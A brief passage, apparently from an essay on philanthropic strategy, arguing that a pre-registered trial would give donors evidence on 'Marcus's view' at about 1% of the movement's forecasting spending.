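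Even a failed trial would give donors direct evidence for Marcus's view, provided the funder had agreed in advance to publish the result. The trial would cost about 1% of what he estimates the movement has already spent on forecasting.
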